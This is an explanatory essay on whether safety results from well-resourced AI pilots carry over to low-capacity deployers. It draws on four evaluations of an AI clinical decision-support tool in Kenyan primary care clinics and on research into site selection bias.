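# Do safety findings from well-resourced AI pilots hold up in low-capacity settings?

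## What a pilot's safety finding measures and what low capacity means

A pilot is a first, limited deployment of a system, usually at selected sites and with extra support, to help decide whether to use it more widely. Hospitals, banks, schools and government departments run pilots of AI systems because testing the model alone cannot show what staff will do with its outputs. If the pilot goes well, other organisations adopt the same system, and many of them have fewer skilled staff, older equipment and no technical support. Kapoor and Lall (2026), in *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale*, describe the move from pilot to wider use as leaving a controlled environment for one where the system has to cope with staff turnover, legacy software, competing incentives and procurement rules.

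Whether the pilot's safety results still hold at that point depends on their external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, sites or conditions outside the study. Medical researchers have worried about this for decades. Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) point out in *Making trials matter* that a clinical trial can be free of bias and still be of no use to a doctor elsewhere.

The deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, faces this question, as distinct from the developer that built the system. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the German engineering association VDE, defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for private use. A change of deployer can matter as much as a change of software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, treats two otherwise identical products as distinct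 devices if their intended contexts of use differ, in its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025).

### The parts of capacity

Capacity means a deployer's ability to run an AI system safely. It has four parts: expertise, monitoring, infrastructure and implementation support. Expertise means that users can judge the system's outputs and someone in the organisation understands where it fails. Monitoring is the means of detecting and responding to errors and harms, such as logs, audits, follow-up calls and a person who reads the incident reports. Infrastructure includes devices, connectivity and records, as well as the laboratory tests, drugs and referral routes needed to act on good advice. Implementation support is the training, coaching, supervision and technical help available to people using the system. All four require staff time,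 which is often what low-capacity sites lack most.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems, which cover much the same ground. Deployers must assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, check that the input data they control suit the system's purpose, and suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Authority is easy to overlook, but a junior clerk who recognises a wrong output may have no power to overrule it. A low-capacity setting is, roughly, one where the deployer could not carry out these duties even if it wanted to.

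An organisation's capacity depends only loosely on the country it is in. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied an AI tool at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. They call the network reasonably well resourced. It has cloud-based records, regular staff training, fairly complete supplies, laboratories and imaging. They credit this investment with making it possible for clinicians to act on the tool's advice. A small practice in a rich country has less capacity than Penda if it adopts a similar tool with no training and no one to check the results.

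The parts of capacity can also vary independently. An office can have fast internet but nobody who audits anything, so a single capacity score would hide which step towards harm the missing part used to block.

### Three kinds of safety finding

A safety finding is an evaluation's claim about harm. The term covers at least three different kinds of claim, and evaluations of Penda's tool, AI Consult, include an example of each.

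One kind of safety finding is a harm rate or, more often, the rate of an event that can lead to harm. Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had asked the tool for advice. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). A reader at another site can at least ask what would change the numerator or denominator of such a rate.

An absence of reported incidents is a weaker claim. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits with and without a later version of the tool, and found no case in the patient safety reports where its advice had actively caused harm. How reassuring this is depends on the detection rate, the share of harms that a site notices and records, because a site that records no harms will report none even if they occur.

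A pilot can also compare care with and without the AI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. A comparison like this accounts for the harm that already occurs without the AI. Its result depends on the site's ordinary care as well as its AI-assisted care. The trial was too small to detect differences in rare severe events, so the investigators warn against reading "no observed difference" as proof of equal safety.

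### From a hazardous output to a harm

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation as one that exposes someone to a hazard, and harm as the injury or damage itself (van Vroonhoven, *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*). The AI equivalent of a hazard is a hazardous output, one that could cause harm if someone acted on it. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), which tests models on radiology questions, includes the same condition, that someone acts on the output, in its measure of high-risk errors.

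Between the output and the injury stands interception: somebody notices the hazardous output and corrects it in time. Even without interception the patient may be lucky. So the harm rate is a product of three factors:

harm rate = rate of hazardous outputs × probability that nobody intercepts one × probability that an unintercepted one causes harm

Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the product is exact even if the factors are not independent. However, all three must come from the same site and the same set of outputs. Combining the interception figure from one study with the output figure from another assumes that the errors in both were equally visible, which may not be true.

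Each factor depends on a different part of capacity. Poor inputs raise the rate of hazardous outputs. Staff with little expertise, or too little time to read the outputs, intercept fewer of them. Whether an unintercepted error harms the patient depends on how frail the patient is and on later checks, such as a pharmacist who queries the dose or a follow-up visit.

| Invented figures | Pilot | Weaker site | Increase |
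|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous outputs per use | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.6-fold |
| Probability that nobody intercepts one | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5-fold |
| Probability that an unintercepted one causes harm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2-fold |
| Harms per 1,000 uses | 0.5 | 8 | 16-fold |

The harm rate rises sixteenfold, although no single factor rises more than fivefold. An evaluator who re-tested only the model's outputs at the weaker site would find a 1.6-fold increase and might well call it tolerable. The pilot could also have missed the problem by chance. A pilot with 2,000 uses would have one harm on average, and more than a third of pilots that size would record none, even with perfect monitoring. The same number of uses at the weaker site would lead to about 16 harms.

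Evaluations seldom measure all three factors, but the review of 1,469 Penda consultations comes close. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared wholly or partly in the clinician's final notes, so 58% got past the clinician. Multiplying the first two factors gives about 46 consultations per 1,000 in which harmful advice entered the record. Follow-up found no resulting adverse outcome, but zero harms in 67 cases is statistically compatible with a true probability of harm of up to a little over 4%. That would mean up to about 2 harms per 1,000 consultations, assuming that follow-up would have found every one. The third factor is the least well measured, and it depends heavily on the care that surrounds the tool.

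There is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability of software failure, so the device regulators' forum, IMDRF, advises that it can help to set it to 1 and estimate risk from the other factors. Here, that means treating the first factor as certain by assuming the output is hazardous, then asking who would notice and what would happen if nobody did, which even a deployer with no data scientists can attempt.

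A pilot's safety finding should count missing advice as an error. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models and clinical AI tools on cases adapted from real requests by primary care doctors for specialist advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. An answer that leaves out an urgent test looks complete, so only a reader who already knows the test is needed can catch the error.

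### Harms averted and net safety

So far the arithmetic counts only the harms an AI system causes. It may also prevent some, by catching a wrong dose or prompting a referral. Net safety is the balance:

net change in harm = harms caused by the AI − harms averted by the AI

Suppose, in the same invented example, that the pilot site has 10 harms per 1,000 uses without the AI, and that the AI prevents a fifth of them. It prevents 2 harms and causes 0.5, a net reduction of 1.5. The weaker site starts with 60 harms per 1,000 because care there is worse. If the AI again prevents a fifth, it prevents 12 harms and causes 8, a net reduction of 4. The AI causes sixteen times as much harm at the weaker site, but people there still benefit more from it than people at the pilot site.

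This result depends on the AI preventing a fifth of existing harms. If staff at the weaker site cannot act on good advice because the drug is out of stock or the laboratory is closed, the AI might prevent only a tenth. It would then prevent 6 harms and cause 8, leaving people worse off overall. To break even, the AI must prevent about 13% of existing harms at the weaker site, compared with 5% at the pilot site.

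Agweyu and colleagues suggest in their trial report that Penda's high standards of care may have left the tool little to improve, and that poorer settings might benefit more. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it, and in their earlier safety review they tied the tool's usefulness to Penda's supplies and training. Where capacity is low, there are more harms an AI could avert, but it averts a smaller share of them. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each system and site.

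Wu and colleagues argue that the harm from using AI should be compared with the harm from the alternative. In their benchmark, doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, against 2.9% to 24.6% for individual AI models. But this comparison makes AI look better than it should, because a nurse without an AI tool still treats the patient. The fair comparison is with what that nurse would have done.

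A favourable balance between harms avoided and harms caused also leaves out how severe the harms are and who suffers them. ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Avoiding two rashes does not make up for causing a death, so the balance needs to be calculated separately for each grade of severity. The people the AI harms are also generally not the ones it saves.

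### Lost benefit and new harm

An AI system can fall short after a pilot without harming anyone. Kapoor and Lall sketch a government department whose AI assistant looked impressive in its pilot. A month later, staff still follow the old process in parallel, and the new system is a side screen that nobody trusts. The department has spent money without getting the improvement it was promised, but citizens are about as well off as before.

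A new harm is different in kind, because it hurts someone who would otherwise have been fine. Treweek and Zwarenstein give the example of the anti-inflammatory drug rofecoxib. An early trial excluded patients with recent cardiovascular events and followed the rest for eight months on average. Patients on rofecoxib had more cardiovascular events than those on the comparison drug, but observers attributed this to a protective effect of the comparison drug. The danger became undeniable only after a later trial, which had longer follow-up and included some patients at higher risk. The manufacturer then withdrew rofecoxib.

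Much research on scaling up programmes measures only whether the average improvement shrinks as a programme spreads. A smaller average doesn't show whether the tool is preventing fewer harms or causing more. In the invented example, the weaker site's net gain of 4 per 1,000 came from 12 harms averted and 8 caused. Another site could reach the same net gain by averting 4 and causing none. That site should try to get more staff to use the tool, but at the weaker site wider use would cause more harms as well as avert more.

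In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a tool caused harm or only failed to help. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the most serious cases in their safety review, many turned out to be judgement calls, and most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. No record shows whether the tool's agreement stopped the clinician from reconsidering, which would be harm, or whether the clinician would have made the mistake anyway.

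### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical research distinguishes efficacy, which is what an intervention achieves under ideal conditions with selected participants, ample resources and close supervision, from effectiveness, which is what it achieves in normal practice. The distinction goes back to two styles of trial that the statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch described in 1967. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* notes that real trials are never purely one style or the other. The gap between ideal conditions and normal practice can be large. Treweek and Zwarenstein cite a survey in which a median of 4% of people with current asthma would have qualified for the 17 major trials behind an international treatment guideline.

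An AI pilot with chosen sites and the developer's engineers on call is closer to a test of efficacy than of effectiveness. These conditions are close to a best case for benefits, so a system that fails to help there will probably not help elsewhere. If the pilot finds serious harm despite all its support, later sites should take that finding very seriously, whereas finding no harm under the same conditions is much weaker evidence about what will happen at those sites. This is a sensible default, but it has exceptions, such as a harmful tool that staff at a later site never use.

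Kent and Kitsios (2009) argue in *Against pragmatism*, a reply to Treweek and Zwarenstein, that an effectiveness trial cannot settle the matter. They compare a treatment effect to weight rather than mass, because it depends on where it is measured. A litre of water weighs a kilogram on Earth and a little over a third of that on Mars, and neither figure is the true one. They agree that results obtained with unusually meticulous care can mislead, and can even harm patients if others generalise from them carelessly. But they object that testing demanding treatments in poorly resourced places can become an excuse for inertia, since it accepts usual care as the standard when improving the site may be the better response.

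Which conditions count as ordinary depends on the setting. Treweek and Zwarenstein mention a Dutch trial of online help for problem drinkers that required internet access, which 88% of people in the Netherlands had at the time, compared with under 30% in Poland. Participants who seemed ordinary to a Dutch reader would therefore look like a selected sample to a Polish one. The Penda trial's investigators fairly describe it as a test of effectiveness, because clinicians could ignore the tool and had no extra incentive to use it. But Penda's normal practice includes regular clinical audits, peer review and performance feedback, so for a clinic that has none of these, the trial is closer to a test of efficacy.

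## One AI tool evaluated repeatedly in Kenyan clinics

Four evaluations of AI Consult cover care given between early 2024 and mid-2025 in the same Kenyan clinic network. The deployer stayed the same, but the version of the tool, the reviewers, the definition of harm and the support for staff changed. The results give some idea of how much a safety finding can vary even before the tool is moved to a lower-capacity site.

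### What Penda had before the tool

Penda opened in 2012 and handles more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a supervised internship year.

In 2017 Penda began recording all visits in Easy Clinic, a cloud-hosted record system that let managers track quality measures in real time. In 2019 it began adding decision trees that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within 12 months, though other quality work was under way at the same time. Penda also uses audits and peer review, and since 2020 it has let any employee file a patient safety report. A clinical quality team reviews every report.

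Penda's clinicians had used software prompts for years before the AI tool was introduced, and their managers could already check whether they acted on them. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) say in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that Penda's clinics are not representative of most in Kenya, because their infrastructure is much more robust and their staff are more used to digital work.

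### Two versions of AI Consult

Version 1 appeared in February 2024 as a button in the patient record. The clinician pressed it and chose a type of advice: a full consultation of several paragraphs, a one-paragraph summary, a management plan or, from September, a critique of the notes. The software then sent the visit's data, without the patient's identity, to an OpenAI language model and displayed the reply. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. In *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (Park, 2025), Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, said that clinicians didn't always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need the guidance. Because the tool gave advice only on request, it could not catch mistakes when clinicians were confident and didn't ask.

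Version 2, from January 2025, runs automatically, without a button. Each time a clinician fills in a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the record system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green shows a tick, and yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can keep their original decision. The instructions to the model describe Penda's setting, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of when to use each colour.

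This design took a lot of local work. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Another early design could trap the user in a cycle of inappropriate red pop-ups. After launch, Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that replies arrived too late to be useful because the number of simultaneous requests had grown. They rewrote the code and brought the average delay under three seconds. Another deployer could buy the repaired software but would need its own staff to find any further faults.

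### Penda's audit of 100 cases

Penda's own quality team ran the first evaluation soon after version 1 went live. They drew 100 cases at random and compared the notes before the AI's advice, the advice and the final notes. They scored each AI reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The threshold for "harmful" was not especially high, since it could include encouraging unnecessary tests or proposing a treatment unsuited to the local setting.

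One case had too little documentation to assess. Of the other 99 replies, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. The team rated none as unsafe, though the true rate of unsafe replies could still be as high as about 3%. It also found no case in which the tool had a harmful effect. Penda's leaders saw the audit as a reason to develop the tool further. The audit was a sensible first check, but the people who scored the replies worked for the organisation that had built the tool.

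### The panel review of 1,469 consultations

In the second evaluation, Agweyu and colleagues also studied version 1 but found a quite different rate of harmful recommendations, 7.8% (115 of 1,469 consultations) from July to September 2024. The physicians rated 37 of the 115 as major concerns and 78 as minor. Unsuitable medication was the most common problem, followed by failure to mention an important alternative diagnosis. Some errors came from local shorthand, as when a clinician wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition" and the model read it as female genital circumcision. The model also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

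If the true rate in Penda's audit had been 7.8%, the chance of finding no harmful reply among 99 would have been roughly 1 in 3,000, so bad luck in sampling can't account for the gap. If only the major concerns count, that chance rises to about 8%, so a stricter definition of harm in the audit could explain much of the gap. The type of advice may also matter, because the panel reviewed only full consultations, which made up 15% of clinicians' interactions with the tool over its first eight months, according to Obong’o and colleagues. Clinicians much preferred the one-paragraph summary, whose error rate the panel did not measure. Its shorter length leaves less room for a bad recommendation but makes it easier to leave something out.

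The panel's 30 members were independent in that they had not built the tool, but Penda's human resources department recruited them. Four of the paper's authors, two of them from Penda, set the reference answers for a calibration exercise that every recruit passed. Most records had a single reviewer, and one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

The review also measured how much risk the tool removed. According to the results section, the tool fully mitigated a risk in 67 of the 552 cases that clinicians amended (12.1%) and partly mitigated one in another 51 (9.2%). The abstract mistakenly reports that it "fully mitigated" risk in all 118 and gives this as 12.1% of amended cases, when 118 is 21%. These 67 cases are a separate count from the 67 harmful recommendations that reached the final notes.

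On these figures, the tool reduced a risk in nearly twice as many consultations as those in which it put harmful advice into the record. There was plenty of risk to reduce, since the panel had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' initial notes and considered the potential harm severe or life-threatening in 9%. The investigators were more troubled that clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but, by the investigators' calculation, only 22% of the beneficial advice.

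That contrast probably exaggerates how readily clinicians accepted bad advice. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of consultations. In many of the major cases, the tool endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so a clinician who changed nothing would appear to have adopted harmful advice. Good advice usually required an edit. Inertia alone would therefore widen the gap between the two percentages, even among clinicians who judged good and bad advice equally well. The study design can't distinguish inertia from actual acceptance of bad advice, because nobody recorded what the clinicians intended before they pressed the button.

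### The 2025 rollout and its active deployment

For the third evaluation, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff co-wrote the paper and selected the 108 physicians who rated the visits. The physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, did not know which visits had involved the AI. They scored the notes from 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, and either of the two lowest scores counted as an error.

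The headline total of 39,849 visits doesn't match the counts that Korom and colleagues list, which are 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, or 39,579 in all. The first count seems to have two digits swapped. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives it as 20,859, which brings the sum to exactly 39,849. The difference is too small to affect any result.

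The split between the first month and the following seven weeks matters much more. In the first month, the induction period, clinicians had initial training but no further push to use the tool, and many ignored the red alerts. Penda then began intensive implementation support, which it calls active deployment. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, and managers explained the tool's strengths and limits. Clinicians who had been writing up visits afterwards learned to do so while the patient was still there, because advice is of little use once the patient has collected the medicine.

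Penda also tracked a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last verdict in at least one category was red. Each clinician with the tool received their own rate and their rank among colleagues, and leaders publicly recognised those who did well.

| Reduction in errors with the AI (95% interval) | Induction month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
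| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could easily be chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active deployment. It is suggestive, but the published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the two periods, and for investigations the change went slightly the other way. The left-in-red rate makes a stronger case. It started at 35–40% in both groups, then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool while staying at about 40% among the rest. (The tool ran silently for the second group, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.)

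Even so, the benefit cannot be attributed entirely to coaching. Penda also fixed the tool's slow replies and adjusted its alert thresholds during the same induction month, and the study did not randomise any clinicians to receive the repaired tool without coaching. The study therefore shows the combined effect of the software, the repairs and the coaching. It is unknown how much of the benefit would remain at a clinic that installed only the software.

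The raters judged clinicians' notes, which the tool is designed to improve. By the end of the study, a typical note ran to about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who records an examination she would have done anyway earns a better score without her patient being any better off. The reported reductions also imply a very high baseline, with treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the AI. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a treatment error was present (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a diagnostic-quality group at the University of California, San Francisco, praised the implementation but cautioned that the high baseline and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the results.

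Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but only about 39% of patients answered.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them from the AI group. The conclusion that the tool never actively caused harm is based on these reports and on a narrow definition of active harm. In three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Penda's reviewers counted these as failures to prevent harm. The panel that reviewed the version 1 consultations might well have called some of them harmful, since it counted omitted diagnoses and endorsements of bad plans.

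One report concerned an infant who died early in the induction month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing, but red alerts were not reliably visible at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Because the model's advice was sound, an evaluation of the model alone would count this case as a success.

### The randomised trial

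Enrolment in the fourth evaluation began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics and could analyse 9,347. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, a much harder test than whether the notes looked better. Treatment failure meant a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient belonged to.

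Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It is odd that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI while the adjusted odds were lower, and the paper contains no explanation.

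The likely reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. The trial randomised clinicians, who varied in where they worked and how many patients they saw. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, for instance because sicker patients go there, the raw comparison blames the AI for the clinic's patients. An invented example with two clinics shows how the reversal works:

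| Treatment failures (invented figures) | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 6 of 600 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

The AI cuts treatment failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the AI because most patients treated with it come from the clinic where more treatments fail. This is known as Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between individual clinicians, which may explain part of the shift.

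The adjusted figure is the better estimate. The trial's estimates for individual clinics are consistent with it, with 14 of the 16 favouring the AI. But this is weaker support than it may seem, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across all clinics.

Public accounts of the trial give different figures. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives only the raw percentages. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures and says it was not statistically significant. Someone who read only one could be misled about which group had more failures.

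The trial may have understated the tool's effect. Clinicians in the two groups shared buildings and could pick up habits from each other. A configuration error also briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool, until staff corrected it. In addition, many of the control clinicians had presumably used AI Consult days earlier in the rollout study, which found that users learned to avoid triggering red alerts. If those habits lasted, the trial compared clinicians using the tool with a control group that had already learned from it.

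### Red alerts and rare harms

The same six physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate, 11 of them plainly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases, presumably because partly following sound advice often left something important undone.

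The 4.2% is only a partial measure of the tool's hazardous outputs because it comes from a sample of red alerts. That sample shows whether the alerts are correct, but not how often the tool displays a green tick beside a dangerous plan. Such false reassurance is harder for clinicians to catch than a mistaken red alert.

In the main analysis, only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of death or hospitalization to a near doubling.

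The paper's abstract calls the AI assistance safe. Its discussion section is more careful. Besides the warning about rare severe events, it notes that the investigators had set no margin in advance for how much extra harm would be acceptable. The trial was instead sized to detect a halving of treatment failure from 2% to 1%.

PATH, the global health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, hired two outside academics during the study to calculate how large a trial of serious adverse events would need to be. Detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times the number enrolled, and the investigators decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, the senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR the number was about 139,000. Penda has around 400,000 visits a year across its clinics, but a single clinic with 30 patients a day would need about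 nine years to see 100,000, so a small deployer could not answer the question from its own records.

### Why the four results differ

| | Penda's audit | Panel review | Rollout study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 1, full consultations only | 2 | 2, with a later release of GPT-4o |
| Reviewers | Penda's quality team | 30 physicians recruited through Penda | 108 physicians selected by OpenAI; Penda's team for safety reports | Six Kenyan family physicians |
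| What counted | Replies scored as actively harmful | Harmful content, including omissions | Errors in notes; reports of advice creating new risk | Treatment failure; unsafe red alerts |
| Support for users | Training at launch | Training and peer support | Coaching, personal feedback and rankings after the first month | Penda's usual support, no added incentives |
| Result | 0 of 99 harmful | 7.8% harmful | 12.7% fewer treatment errors in the main period; no active harm reported | 2.2% against 2.0% failed; 4.2% of red alerts unsafe |

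The harm figures (0%, 7.8%, none reported, 4.2%) don't show that the tool got worse and then better, because the evaluations used different denominators and defined harm differently. The largest increase, from 0% to 7.8%, came between two evaluations of the same version.

Both later studies found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but neither found a clear improvement in how patients fared. In the University of Birmingham release, Mateen called the trial's result "reassuring but also sobering". His co-author Alastair Denniston pointed out there that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change outcomes. Similarly, where most patients recover whatever the clinician does, many of the tool's mistakes will do no visible harm. The same mistakes may do more harm in a clinic whose patients are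 less likely to recover without the right treatment.

### Clinics outside Penda

All four evaluations took place in one private urban network. Agweyu and colleagues caution in the trial report that rural, periurban and public clinics may have different patients, staffing and infrastructure. Their trial also left out patients who needed emergency stabilisation and those whom researchers could not contact afterwards, and both groups could well be larger at a remote public clinic.

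Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that, even at Penda, unreliable internet often delayed version 1's replies. They also complained that it recommended drugs that are not available in Kenya. The researchers recommend that a clinic check its electricity, devices and connectivity before installing such a tool. They also recommend digitising most of its clinical records first, because the model can only respond to what someone has typed in.

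Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, an opinion article about the rollout study, warned against announcing success before the evidence was complete. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active". At Penda, the quality team provided much of that oversight voluntarily. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, and in their panel review, Agweyu and colleagues doubt that deployers will monitor tools continuously unless a rule requires it.

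The trial found that the AI's effect varied little between the 16 clinics. This is weak evidence that the effect would be similar elsewhere, because the clinics share a record system, a quality programme and management, which are the things other sites are most likely to lack. Even for another clinic of the same type, the plausible range of effects is wider than the interval around the average effect.

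## How the choice of pilot sites biases the result

Penda was a natural place to test AI Consult because it already had electronic records and a quality team. Those features also made the tool more likely to work safely there. Evaluators call the resulting error site selection bias, which arises when the sites studied differ from later sites in ways that affect the result.

### How sites come to be studied

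Participation in most multi-site randomised trials is voluntary, and sites often opt out, according to *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022). *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) mentions a US job training evaluation whose organisers approached 200 sites, of which 16 eventually agreed to take part.

A site that volunteers also has to be able to run a study, which takes enough patients or customers, usable records and managers who can follow a protocol. Allcott compared 35 microfinance institutions that had partnered with researchers on randomised trials to 1,868 that had not. The partners averaged 850,000 borrowers, compared with 50,000 for the others, and were eight years older. They were less well staffed, though, with about 220 borrowers per staff member, compared with 130 at the others.

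People tend to put pilots where they expect them to succeed. A World Bank blog post on Allcott's work gives the example of a pilot that succeeds because of local capacity that other areas lack. Organisations that believe their programme works are also more willing to let outsiders measure it. AI developers have similar reasons to give early access to customers who are likely to do well.

This bias can arise without bad faith. Allcott points out that when a programme can only expand slowly, it is cost-effective to start with the most responsive people. Starting with them is also the careful choice when a system is risky.

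### Why more pilots of the same kind do not help

A site's characteristics bias the result only if they affect both its chance of joining the pilot and the result it gets there. For a large number of pilot sites, the size of the bias is:

average at pilot sites − average at all sites = covariance between a site's chance of joining and its result ÷ average chance of joining

This formula does not include the number of pilot sites. Adding sites reduces random error, but if the new sites join in the same way as the old ones, the average still settles on the wrong value.

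The invented harm rates from earlier were 0.5 per 1,000 uses at a strong site and 8 at a weaker one. If a fifth of all clinics are strong, the true average is 6.5 harms per 1,000 uses. But if strong clinics are ten times as likely to join a pilot, 71% of the pilot clinics will be strong, and the pilots will average about 2.6. With ten pilot clinics, the average would usually fall between 0.5 and 4.7. With 100, it would usually fall between 2.0 and 3.3, so adding clinics narrows the range but doesn't correct the bias.

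Randomisation within the pilot doesn't remove this bias. As *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains, a randomised trial gives unbiased estimates for the sites in it. The bias comes from differences between those sites and the places where the programme will be used, and the trial's own results cannot reveal it.

### The Opower energy reports

Researchers can rarely measure site selection bias, because few programmes go through rigorous trials at more than a handful of sites. A programme run by Opower, an American company, was an exception. Opower worked with electricity utilities to send households a two-page letter comparing their energy use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and giving tips for saving energy. By February 2013, 58 utilities had run 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households.

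Allcott tested how well the first ten sites could have predicted the average effect at the next 101. Conditions were favourable for prediction because the ten sites were spread around the country and had 508,000 households between them, with data on characteristics such as income, heating and house size. Allcott used two standard methods to adjust for differences between these households and those at later sites. One assumed that the effect changed in a straight line with each characteristic. The other gave more weight to households resembling those at the later sites.

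| | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by the straight-line method | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by reweighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or about a half and a third of the true effect. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

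The straight-line adjustment made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others and were more common at the later sites, so the adjustment raised the predicted savings. Accounting for heating was sound, but other differences between the sites reduced savings by more. The predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the actual results.

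Early replications would have been falsely reassuring here, because each of the first 11 sites saved at least 1.34%. Of the next 100 sites, 67 saved less than that, and the 46 that started after January 2012 averaged only 1.05%. The average for the first ten sites differed from the average for the rest by 0.41 percentage points, whereas ten sites chosen at random would typically have differed by about 0.15, judging by how much the sites varied.

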